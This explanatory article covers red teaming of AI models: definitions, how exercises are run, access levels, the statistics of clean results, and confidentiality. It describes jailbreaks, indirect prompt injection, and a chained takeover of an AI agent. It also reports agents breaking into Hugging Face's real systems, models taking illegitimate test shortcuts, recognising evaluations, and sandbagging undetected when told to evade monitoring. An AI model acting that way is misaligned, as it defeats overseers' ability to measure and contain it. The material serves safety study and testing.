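# Red teaming of AI models: practice, confidentiality and compulsory audits

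## What red teaming is and how it differs from an evaluation and an audit

Red teaming is a structured, adversarial search for flaws in an AI model or in a system built around one. With the developer's consent, testers act as attackers and try to make the model do things the developer meant to prevent. They collect findings, which are recorded flaws with evidence that they exist, so that someone can fix them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, use red teaming alongside standardised tests and outside reviews. The three support quite different claims about a model, though people often treat them as one activity. These differences are central to most disputes over secrecy and compulsory audits.

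### From war games to language models

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites histories that trace red teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religious life. By the 1960s the US military was using "red team" for a group that modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, and "blue team" for one that represented the United States. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations of this kind. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, used a red and a blue team to help decide which contractor should get an experimental aircraft contract. The red team's job in these exercises was to keep planners from mistaking their own assumptions for facts. It did this by thinking like an opponent or simply arguing the other side, not by breaking into anything.

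Computer security borrowed the term and gave it a narrower meaning. A security red team copies the tactics of a real attacker against a particular network or building, and usually tries to get in. A penetration test is similar, but the defenders typically know that the testers are coming. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, describes red teaming in cybersecurity as relatively mature and well understood. It helps that testers can easily tell whether they succeeded, for example in reaching a server.

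Red teams that test language models, the software behind chatbots, act as attackers just as network red teams do, but their success is harder to define. In a typical exercise they receive a list of things the model should not do and prompt it repeatedly, changing strategy, until it does one of them. A network has a set of permitted users, so testers can show that they gained unauthorised access, but deciding that a model's reply is harmful takes judgement. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk tested. Of these, 69 covered only risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 covered only risks that the survey treats as unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data, while 14 covered both kinds and two covered neither. When a company runs its own exercise, the company usually decides what counts as a flaw.

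### The definition of October 2023

The White House's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under this definition, the testing often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and is most often done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. The order's examples of flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, "limitations" and risks of misuse.

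The qualifiers "often" and "most often" make the definition too broad, because they leave the developer's cooperation, a dedicated team and adversarial methods optional. The definition requires only organised testing that looks for flaws, so a fixed list of exam questions with automatic marking would arguably qualify. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy made the similar point that the order's concept extends beyond security and does not necessarily involve attacks. Participants in the CSET workshop generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, but CSET also records a dissenting view that the term now covers safety testing in which nobody imitates an adversary.

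Feffer and colleagues note that the wording also leaves open which flaws red teaming can be expected to catch, who besides the developer should take part and with what resources, how testers should document and report what they find, and whether the exercise is enough by itself. They studied six exercises and the 104 papers and found no agreed answers. They concluded that public talk of red teaming does more to calm regulators than to offer them anything concrete, and that using it as a cure-all "verges on security theater". Their criticism is aimed more at the term than at the practice. They report that in all six exercises, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

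President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), so the definition no longer has any official force. A stricter definition that keeps the adversarial search and the developer's consent as conditions is more useful anyway. Many people attack models without consent, and their legal and practical position differs enough to need separate mention whenever it comes up.

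### Neighbouring terms

Red teaming differs from evaluations and audits in what people look for, who does the work, what standard they apply, and what conclusions the result justifies.

Of the terms close to red teaming, "evaluation" has the least settled meaning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, uses it for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses a model or the organisation that runs it, which makes red teaming one kind of evaluation. In the narrower sense, which allows a comparison with red teaming, an evaluation is a test that measures a capability or behaviour by a fixed procedure and gives a score. Two competent groups who run the same evaluation on the same model should get roughly the same score, whereas two red teams may well find different flaws because so much depends on the testers' skill.

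Capability elicitation means getting a model to do the most it can. CSET found the distinction between this and red teaming particularly unclear, and people often use the terms interchangeably. Feffer and colleagues noticed that some early work on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which the testers called red teaming, looked more like open-ended exploration of what the underlying model could do. The version of the model being tested can help distinguish them. Testers measuring capability want the safeguards removed, because refusals hide what the model can do, but the safeguards must be on if the goal is to attack those of a product.

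A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws that fit published rules. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, ending in a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues describe a frontier AI audit as using deep access to non-public information both to verify a company's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

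Embedded assessment is a review by outsiders who have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The closest arrangement in Brundage and colleagues' proposal has auditors work inside the company's security boundary, on corporate devices and under confidentiality obligations. "Embedded" refers to the level of access, so an embedded assessor might red team, evaluate or audit.

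| Activity | What people look for | Who looks | Standard | What the result licenses one to say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Ways to make a model or system fail or do harm | Staff or outsiders, with the developer's consent | The developer's rules for the model, or the testers' judgement of harm | This flaw exists in this version |
| Capability elicitation | The most a model can do | Staff or outsiders, often with safeguards removed | None needed | The model can do at least this |
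| Evaluation | A measurement of a capability or behaviour | Anyone with the access to run the procedure | A fixed procedure and scoring rule | The model got this score on this test |
| Bug bounty | Single flaws that fit published rules | Any outsider the rules admit | The rules of the programme | This reported flaw exists |
| Audit | Whether claims are true and practices adequate | A qualified, independent party | A law, an industry standard or the company's own policy | The claim holds, or fails, with a given degree of confidence |
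| Embedded assessment | How things stand inside the developer | Outsiders with employee-like access | Whatever the mandate names | On what the assessors could see, this was the position |

### Existence proof and assurance

CSET states the central limit of red teaming: it can prove that a weakness exists, but cannot guarantee that none does. One recorded failure is enough to prove that a model has a flaw. Proving that it doesn't have that flaw would mean ruling out failure on every possible input, which for a language model includes conversations of any length, in any language, with anything attached. Testers can try only a tiny part of these, however much effort they make. Further failed attacks can't prove that the flaw is absent, but they may justify more confidence that it is. How much more is a statistical question that depends on how the exercise was run.

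This imbalance grows over time because developers keep changing the model, its safeguards and the software around it. A flaw that testers find remains a fact about the version they tested, but a clean result may not hold for later versions. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an audit's accurate conclusions can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

Red teaming gives the developer a list of problems with a model, and the model becomes safer only if the developer acts on that list. According to CSET, however, when a company announces that it will red-team a model for safety, people often take this as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards.

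An auditor can reach a conclusion when a red team cannot, mostly because the auditor takes on a smaller claim. An auditor might check whether a company ran the tests that its policy promised, on the version it released, before the release date. That question concerns a finite set of records, so the auditor can read them, interview the people involved and answer yes or no. The answer still comes with a degree of confidence, for which Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception, though they concede that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

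The same asymmetry applies at those upper levels. To be sure that a company has hidden nothing, an auditor must confirm that it has disclosed every relevant system, training run and internal process, which means confirming that no undisclosed ones exist. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. Assurance is therefore justified confidence in a stated conclusion, short of proof. Financial auditors call the public's failure to see this the "expectations gap", because people believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while the auditors' actual mandate is more modest.

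Feffer and colleagues cite the security researchers Wood and Duggan, who wrote in 2000 that red teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one risks reducing how much people share about possible vulnerabilities. An engineer who expects to be judged may not mention a weak spot that they would show to someone who came to help. Much of the case for confidential testing depends on this effect, which is plausible, but Feffer and colleagues cite no measurement of it.

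### Who takes part

Because the developer controls the model, it decides who may test which version and what happens to the findings. Its internal red team knows the system best but reports to the same management that wants to release it. Feffer and colleagues think such a team will probably never recommend blocking a release, and that outsiders might but often lack the power to block one. All six exercises they studied found problematic behaviour. The developers proposed or made various repairs, but no exercise led a developer to withhold its model.

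A contracted outsider brings skills the company lacks and works under the terms of a contract. An independent researcher has no contract and often no permission, and generally tests the public version of the product. Many invited testers have no greater access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of ordinary users.

Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release by agreement with the developers. An auditor has to be independent of the company under review, which is difficult when that company pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the regulator set minimum standards, accredit or supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones, while doing little of the testing itself.

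### Three hard cases

Hiring a red team does not amount to having an audit, though an auditor can use one. Suppose a developer pays a contractor to attack a model in the weeks before release. The contractor is an independent third party and may write a formal report, but the work is still red teaming because the developer chose the scope and no outside standard applies. The report can establish the flaws it lists, but not whether others exist. If the developer had instead asked the contractor to check a published claim, such as that its safeguards resist a defined class of attack, the same prompts could have served as evidence in an audit. Brundage and colleagues want adversarial testing at the core of audits that deal with misuse and security.

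A government institute's tests of a model's hacking skill are harder to classify. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release for national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The White House's 2026 Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, went further on cybersecurity. According to a summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order directs agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

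A scored benchmark is an evaluation, and getting a meaningful score from the model requires elicitation. Strong hacking skill isn't the kind of flaw a red team looks for, since the model may be working as its developer intended. The threshold is used to sort models, not to check whether the developer kept its commitments, so the exercise only slightly resembles an audit. Taft also notes that developers take part voluntarily and that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. If the same officials then use prompts to try to get past the released product's safeguards against hacking requests, they are red teaming. One institute can do both in a week, and readers can't tell which it did from a press release that mentions only "government testing".

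The remaining case is an auditor who checks whether a developer ran the tests it had promised, possibly without ever interacting with the model. This is verification, which Brundage and colleagues define as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and the auditor judges the developer against its own policy. A developer that promised weak tests and ran them all would pass, so a favourable conclusion does not show that the model is safe or that the tests were adequate. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures rather than just tick boxes. But an auditor needs some agreed standard of adequate testing to fail a developer for weak tests. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for outside assessment of frontier models as still nascent.

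## How a red-team exercise on a frontier model is run

The red-team exercises that developers and governments have described since 2025 follow much the same steps, and the choices made at each step determine how much confidence a clean result justifies. The developer and the testers first choose the threats, agree on the rules and arrange access. Testers then attack the model by hand or with other models. The outputs are then graded and the flaws ranked. The developer fixes what it can, the testers try again if there is time, and the exercise ends with a written report.

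### Threats and rules

A chatbot accepts any text, so testers have to decide which harms to look for before they start. Developers mostly begin with their own policies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how UK AISI attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse, using OpenAI's policies to define misuse. US CAISI looked for ways to hijack ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. The two teams worked in the same summer but were very unlikely to find the same flaws because they had different targets. Anthropic also brings in outside experts to test in depth how its models handle particular policy topics.

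The organisers of a public competition in spring 2025 defined their threats much more precisely. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, ran the competition with sponsorship from AISI and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent (a model that acts through software tools), a set of simulated tools, a goal for the attacker and detailed criteria for success. The goals fell into four groups: leaking confidential information, adopting a forbidden objective, producing prohibited content and taking prohibited actions.

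Specific goals make grading easier, because anyone can check whether the agent sent a file or bought an item. They also focus testers on harms that have already been identified. Open-ended probing may reveal a harm that nobody listed, but the testers and the developer then have no agreed criterion for calling it a flaw.

The rules of engagement set which systems testers may touch, which safeguards stay on, how testers handle harmful output and when they must stop. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists such rules among the legal safeguards for outside testing, along with non-disclosure agreements, which also affect who may publish. It adds practical controls from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of each tester's actions.

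Tests of agents also need a technical boundary, because the model can act outside the exercise. The competition used simulated tools, so no real purchase took place when an agent bought something forbidden. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes stricter controls on training and evaluation after agents in one of the company's tests broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

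### What each level of access makes possible

The developer decides how much of the model the testers can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts testing techniques by the access they need. The table follows that scheme and adds model versions without refusal training, which a developer can supply with or without access to the model's internals.

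| Access | What it lets testers do | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Attack by hand, reuse attacks that beat other models, run automated searches that learn from the replies | Rare failures that nobody thinks to try; which component failed |
| Partial internals (grey-box), such as the probability of each possible next word | Tell that an attack is getting closer before the visible reply changes | Flaws that only a search through the whole model would expose |
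| Full internals (white-box) | Calculate which changes push the model towards a forbidden output, study its mechanisms, retrain it to uncover dormant abilities | Whether an ordinary user could cause the same failure |
| A version without refusal training (helpful-only) | Measure what the model can do once its refusals are gone | How well the released product's safeguards hold |
| Documents, data and internal test results (outside-the-box) | Aim at known weak points and examine how the developer trained the model | Whatever the documents leave out |

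Output-only testing puts testers in the position of an ordinary attacker, so a customer could also produce any break they find. However, as Casper and colleagues point out, testers have to rely on hunches about which inputs to try. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

Testers with full access to a model's internals have its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and its gradients, which show how small changes would alter its output. They can then use a computer to calculate attacks that a person would have to find by chance. Casper and colleagues argue that a model that withstands such attacks deserves more confidence than one that has faced only weaker ones. For developers worried about theft, they describe an arrangement in which testers can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy its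 weights.

In the government exercises of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave testers much more access than customers get, though neither company lists model weights among what it shared. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received versions of its system ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with details of the safeguards' design and a record of known weaknesses. They also saw live scores from the classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for harmful content. These scores showed them how narrowly an attack had failed, whereas a customer learns only that the system has blocked a message. OpenAI let AISI read its safety monitors' chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. It also switched off selected safeguards so that AISI could probe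 the others one at a time.

Both companies plausibly credit this access with faster and deeper discoveries, but neither reports a comparison with an equally skilled team that had less access, so nobody can tell how much it contributed. The access also makes it harder to judge how urgent a finding is. OpenAI notes that AISI found some failures that would have been much harder for malicious users without its access to find. A developer may rightly treat such a flaw as less urgent, or may use that difficulty as an excuse to neglect it.

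Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that combine depth of access with the amount of information testers receive. They think the lowest level, which provides the model's outputs and minimal information, might suit a minor update. The middle level adds partial access to the model's internals and substantial information, for a release with a significant jump in capability. Full access to the internals and comprehensive information might suit a step change, or a case where the decision to release depends on the result. They concede that a tester who can retrain a model and inspect its classifiers learns what a criminal would want to know, and that the developer's staff have to supervise the work. They think developers can probably manage both problems. However, much of their case rests on practice in other industries, and they acknowledge that some of the privacy-preserving software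 they favour still needs to become more efficient.

Red teams also run capability evaluations on versions without refusal training to estimate how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute had three OpenAI models attack a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI cautions that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards engaged, and it treats them as a minimum for what the models can do.

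### Experts, crowds and attacking models

Expert teams are small, but they can connect flaws that look harmless separately. In July 2025, for example, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent with a team of specialists in computer security and in AI agents. They used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released product. They found two conventional software flaws, which they first thought were useless because of other protections in the product's design. When they combined those flaws with an attack on the model itself, about half their attempts succeeded. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

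Some red-team exercises recruit a crowd to get more attackers and more variety. In 2022 Anthropic published a set of attacks that crowdworkers had written by hand against its early models, and crowd exercises have since grown much larger. The Gray Swan competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and drew almost 2,000 participants. They attacked agents built on 22 models from eight developers, including some models not yet on the market, and the organisers hid which model was which. New scenarios appeared in four weekly waves. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes, awarded for the total number of successful attacks, speed and being first.

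Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and attackers achieved every target behaviour. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a higher overall success rate, 12.7%, because it measures success per user session, and a session can contain many attempts. The rate was 5.7% for attacks through the chat window and 27.1% for indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Comparing success rates between red-team reports therefore requires checking whether they use the same denominator.

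The organisers then kept 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark and replayed them on 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. Within 10 attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. These results are for attacks that had already worked at least once, so an attacker starting from nothing would succeed less often.

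AI models can carry out attacks at a scale that people can't match. OpenAI uses one called GPT-Red both to train its models to resist attacks and to test them. A model trained against one attacker may learn to beat only that attacker, so the company took half the attacks in its fixed tests of GPT-6 Astra from a model that was not used in the training. It also used attackers that hold a conversation, read the replies and change their approach. For these, it counts a defence as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts, which reflects an attacker's view better than an average does.

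Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all these tests. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted the attack on 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan also tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its competitions and found that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

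Some of the improvement comes from how OpenAI chose the tests. It generated the fixed set by telling attacking models to break earlier GPT models, so those models were likely to score low, as OpenAI points out. Results against the held-out attackers are better evidence of real progress. OpenAI also ran its jailbreak tests on the main model without the classifiers that protect the public product, so these tests measure only one layer of the defence.

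### Grading outputs and ranking flaws

The competition produced 1.8 million conversations, too many for people to read, so an automated judge assessed them first and participants could appeal its decisions to human experts from AISI. The organisers later used a stricter automated judge when they picked attacks for the benchmark.

At this scale, even a good judge that wrongly marked only 1% of the failed attempts as successes would add about 17,000 false breaks to the total, more than a quarter of the number reported. Appeals would presumably correct few of these, because participants have no reason to contest a prize awarded by mistake. The error rate in the competition may have been much lower than 1%, but readers need to know it, particularly when the true success rate is small.

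Harmful text is harder to grade than a forbidden purchase. A model may answer a question about weapons confidently but wrongly, and a judge without expertise could mark the answer as dangerous. OpenAI's graders for conversational attacks assess whether a reply could meaningfully help someone do harm. Anthropic says its helpful-only versions allowed the government testers to score harmful outputs more precisely, presumably because these versions showed what the model's full answer would have been.

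After grading, testers judge how severe each finding is, but developers share no common scale for this. A universal jailbreak, one method that works across a whole class of harmful requests, is worse than a trick that unlocks a single answer. Testers also weigh how much real help the output gives, how much skill and time the attack took, and whether the developer's monitoring would have caught the attacker. The news site The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. That attack is within reach of a talented amateur. The universal attack on the full system that AISI found near the end of its 2025 work with OpenAI is not, because it took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings along the way.

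A finding's severity ranking may need to be revised. The two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent would have scored close to zero on the first day. A developer should therefore keep a list of its low-severity findings and review it whenever a new finding arrives.

### Fixing, retesting and reporting

AISI's work with OpenAI ran from May 2025 through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, change how it enforced its policies, and retrain its classifiers. OpenAI's other tests of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns.

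The choice between a patch and a redesign matters more than the speed of the response. A patch stops the reported attack and perhaps very similar ones. Casper and colleagues warn that training a model on examples of its failures, which is the main repair available when testers see only its outputs, can leave the underlying problem in place. Anthropic patched several weaknesses that the government testers found. For one universal jailbreak, it decided that a patch would not be enough and restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

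In a proper retest, testers repeat the original attack, try variations on it, and rerun old attacks that earlier versions had learned to resist. OpenAI calls this last step regression testing. It is necessary because resistance can get worse from one model to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted when both new models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Testers should also send harmless requests, since a safeguard that blocks everything would pass every other check. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it chose a temporarily wider safety margin against cyber jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false alarms.

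A release date also puts more time pressure on retesting than on any other step. After AISI reported its six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several updates to the safeguards. AISI couldn't verify the final configuration because the version it had to test had a configuration problem, so it couldn't confirm whether the updates had worked.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what the report of an outside assessment should disclose: the system tested, its tools and test software, the methods for drawing out its capabilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. The list is sensible, but a short summary can rarely cover it all. Anthropic says in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". This does not rule out less serious jailbreaks, and to judge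 the claim a reader needs to know what counts as critical, who searched and for how long.

The detailed accounts of the 2025 government exercises come from the two companies, which had an interest in presenting the exercises favourably. AISI and NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirmed that the work took place and referred readers to the companies' posts. NIST also credited CAISI's research with concrete security improvements. AISI judged that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger, but it was OpenAI that made this judgement public.

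### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so lucky a run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The success rate could therefore be as high as about 1% per attempt. Dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

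If 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker who tries 1,000 times should expect about ten successes. The chance that all 1,000 attempts fail is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The true rate may be far below 1%, or zero, but 300 attempts without a success aren't enough to distinguish a model that never fails from one that a patient attacker will soon break.

By the same reasoning, after *n* clean attempts, the 95% upper bound on the chance that an attacker with *m* attempts succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.05^(*m*/*n*). If the attacker has as many attempts as the testers had, the bound is 95%, which offers little reassurance. To bring it down to 5%, the testers need about 58 times as many clean attempts as the attacker will make. Against an attacker with 1,000 attempts, that means more than 58,000 attempts without a success.

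Only automated attacks or a very large crowd can produce such numbers, and current models can fail even on a single attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results from late 2026, reports a 1.4% chance that GPT-6.2 Astra fails within one attempt on its test of safeguards against chemical weapons misuse, and a 5.7% chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts would be about 76%.

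### Why real attempts don't fit the formula

Real attempts are not independent, and this can make a result with no successes much weaker evidence than it looks. If ten testers produce the 300 attempts by each trying 30 small variations on a single idea, and the variations of an idea all succeed or fail together, the exercise amounts to ten trials. The upper bound on the success rate of a new idea is then 26% instead of 1%. Prizes can encourage this repetition, because testers paid for each break will reuse what works. In the Gray Swan competition, one attack template with minimal changes succeeded on 58% of the behaviours when the organisers tried it on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

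Dependence between attempts can also make the formula overstate the risk. Suppose a model always fails on one harmful request in a hundred and never on the others. Its average failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who wants one of the other ninety-nine will never succeed, however many times they try. Gray Swan's figure of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra within 15 attempts is an average across behaviours. If attempts were independent, the figure for 100 attempts would be about 45%. The true figure would be lower if the failures are concentrated in a few weak scenarios, and higher if attackers learn from each failure, as people do. A report should therefore give results by scenario and by number of attempts, as well as an average.

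Grading errors also change the bound. If the judge misses half of all successful attacks, 300 attempts with no recorded success are compatible with a success rate of up to about 2%, rather than 1%.

Testers also differ from the people they imitate. AISI's team had internal documents, could see the monitors' reasoning and did not risk account bans. A criminal would have none of these advantages, so the team could achieve more per hour. But a criminal may have months to work and can wait for somebody else to publish a method. Competition participants attack for money and rank, and may choose the easiest scenario over the most harmful one.

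Account bans can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who is banned after 20 attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding first. An attacker who opens a new account after each ban can soon reach 1,000 attempts, but at greater expense. OpenAI similarly argues that its monitoring would probably have flagged and eventually banned anyone who tried to develop the attacks that AISI found towards the end. This argument is reasonable for a product that runs on the developer's servers, but it depends on how easily a banned user can return. A red team can test that only if the exercise includes bans.

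### Short windows, test recognition and early dangers

Outside testers often have very little time. Charnock and colleagues found that AISI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A short window can produce findings, as AISI broke GPT-5.5 in six hours. It is much less suited to showing that a model has no flaws, and it leaves almost no time to redesign a safeguard and test it again. Both companies in the 2025 exercises concluded that sustained work yields more than a single evaluation. Government testers receive some models only after release, if at all. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in 2026. A later review can still find problems, but the developer then has to fix a product that customers are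 already using.

More time doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI looks for what it calls metagaming, the model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI can count only the reasoning that the model writes out. It also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that when staff instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. A low count could therefore mean that the model seldom recognises tests, or that it recognises them but seldom writes this down.

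OpenAI reported, in a passage thezvi quotes, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi concludes that, without a change of course, people should assume future Astra models will always detect when they are being tested. An increase between two models doesn't establish "always", but an evaluator would be unwise to assume that future models won't detect a test.

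Suppose a model recognises 90% of test attempts as tests and never fails in those, but never mistakes a real attempt for a test. A 1% failure rate in testing would then correspond to 10% in use. More test attempts would only measure the misleading 1% more precisely.

A model's ability to recognise tests is probably less of a problem for jailbreak testing than for tests of how an agent behaves when nobody is attacking it. A red-teamer's request for help with a weapon looks much like a criminal's, so any extra caution it triggers should appear in real use too. A model can more easily tell an artificial workplace with a tempting shortcut from a real one. OpenAI built a test of this kind after the Hugging Face incident, with very hard hacking tasks and an illegitimate way to obtain the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt at the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI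 warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. Better behaviour is the natural explanation for so large a difference, but the test alone can't rule out that Astra avoided the shortcut partly because it recognised the test.

Finally, most exercises test a version close to release, but a model can do damage long before that. During training it may already have tools and considerable skill, at a time when its developer knows least about how it will behave. Staff may then use it for real work for some time before outsiders see it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews at each stage from training to release. The company also has teams of its strongest models continuously attack its own training environment, to see whether they can reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated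 from. These attacks test whether the environment can contain a model, whereas a release test examines the finished model and its safeguards. A red team that receives only the finished version cannot discover that an earlier one could have escaped, especially if later training removed the behaviour.

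## What is kept confidential, from whom, and who may publish

Examining a model during training requires working inside the developer's company, with systems and documents that few outsiders see. Developers have begun to give assessors this access, but they want a say in what the assessors tell others. Both sides call such work confidential, a term that covers very different arrangements.

### Kinds of confidentiality

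A developer can keep five things about a test confidential: that it took place, the testers' method, their findings, the company's fixes, and any trade secrets the testers came across. The reasons for secrecy vary, as does how long they last. A working jailbreak is usually most dangerous before the fix, whereas a training method stays valuable for as long as rivals lack it. Anthropic gives both kinds of reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying that malicious actors could use some of its safety information and that other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. A confidentiality clause broad enough to protect every trade secret will often hide embarrassing findings too, though companies don't give embarrassment as a reason for secrecy.

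A developer may also keep information from the public, rivals, regulators, courts or its own staff. CAISI's testers knew how to take over ChatGPT Agent about two months before OpenAI told the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that findings may go to everyone inside a company or only to a few individuals. An engineer who isn't told about a flaw can repeat it in the next system. Courts may also find it easier to demand documents that a developer has shared with outsiders. Developers often withhold information from the testers too, which limits what the testers can publish.

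Two confidential tests of OpenAI's systems differed in what was kept confidential, from whom, and who could publish. In 2023 the company opened a bug bounty whose rules forbade researchers from publicly disclosing the flaws they submitted, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. In the summer of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reviewed the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the terms of that review.

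| | Bug bounty, 2023 | Review of agent monitoring, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| That the test took place | Only the programme was public | Public ten weeks after the work ended |
| Method | Known to the finder and OpenAI | Public in outline |
| Finding | Known to the finder and OpenAI | 61 pages for OpenAI, a broad summary for the public |
| Fix | OpenAI could patch without telling anyone | OpenAI reported patches, which the evaluators had not verified |
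| Trade secrets | The finder had no inside access | The evaluators saw internal code and documents |

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the two organizations' public summary, and they had no right to reveal the redactions, so readers could not tell what OpenAI had removed. A bounty hunter, by contrast, agreed to say nothing, so nobody could mistake the silence for a clean result.

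### When the developer was the publisher

In September 2023 OpenAI invited outside experts to join a paid red-teaming network. It warned applicants that projects were often covered by a nondisclosure agreement, a contract not to reveal what one learns, or stayed confidential indefinitely. Members could still publish their other research, but OpenAI largely decided whether their red-teaming findings became public.

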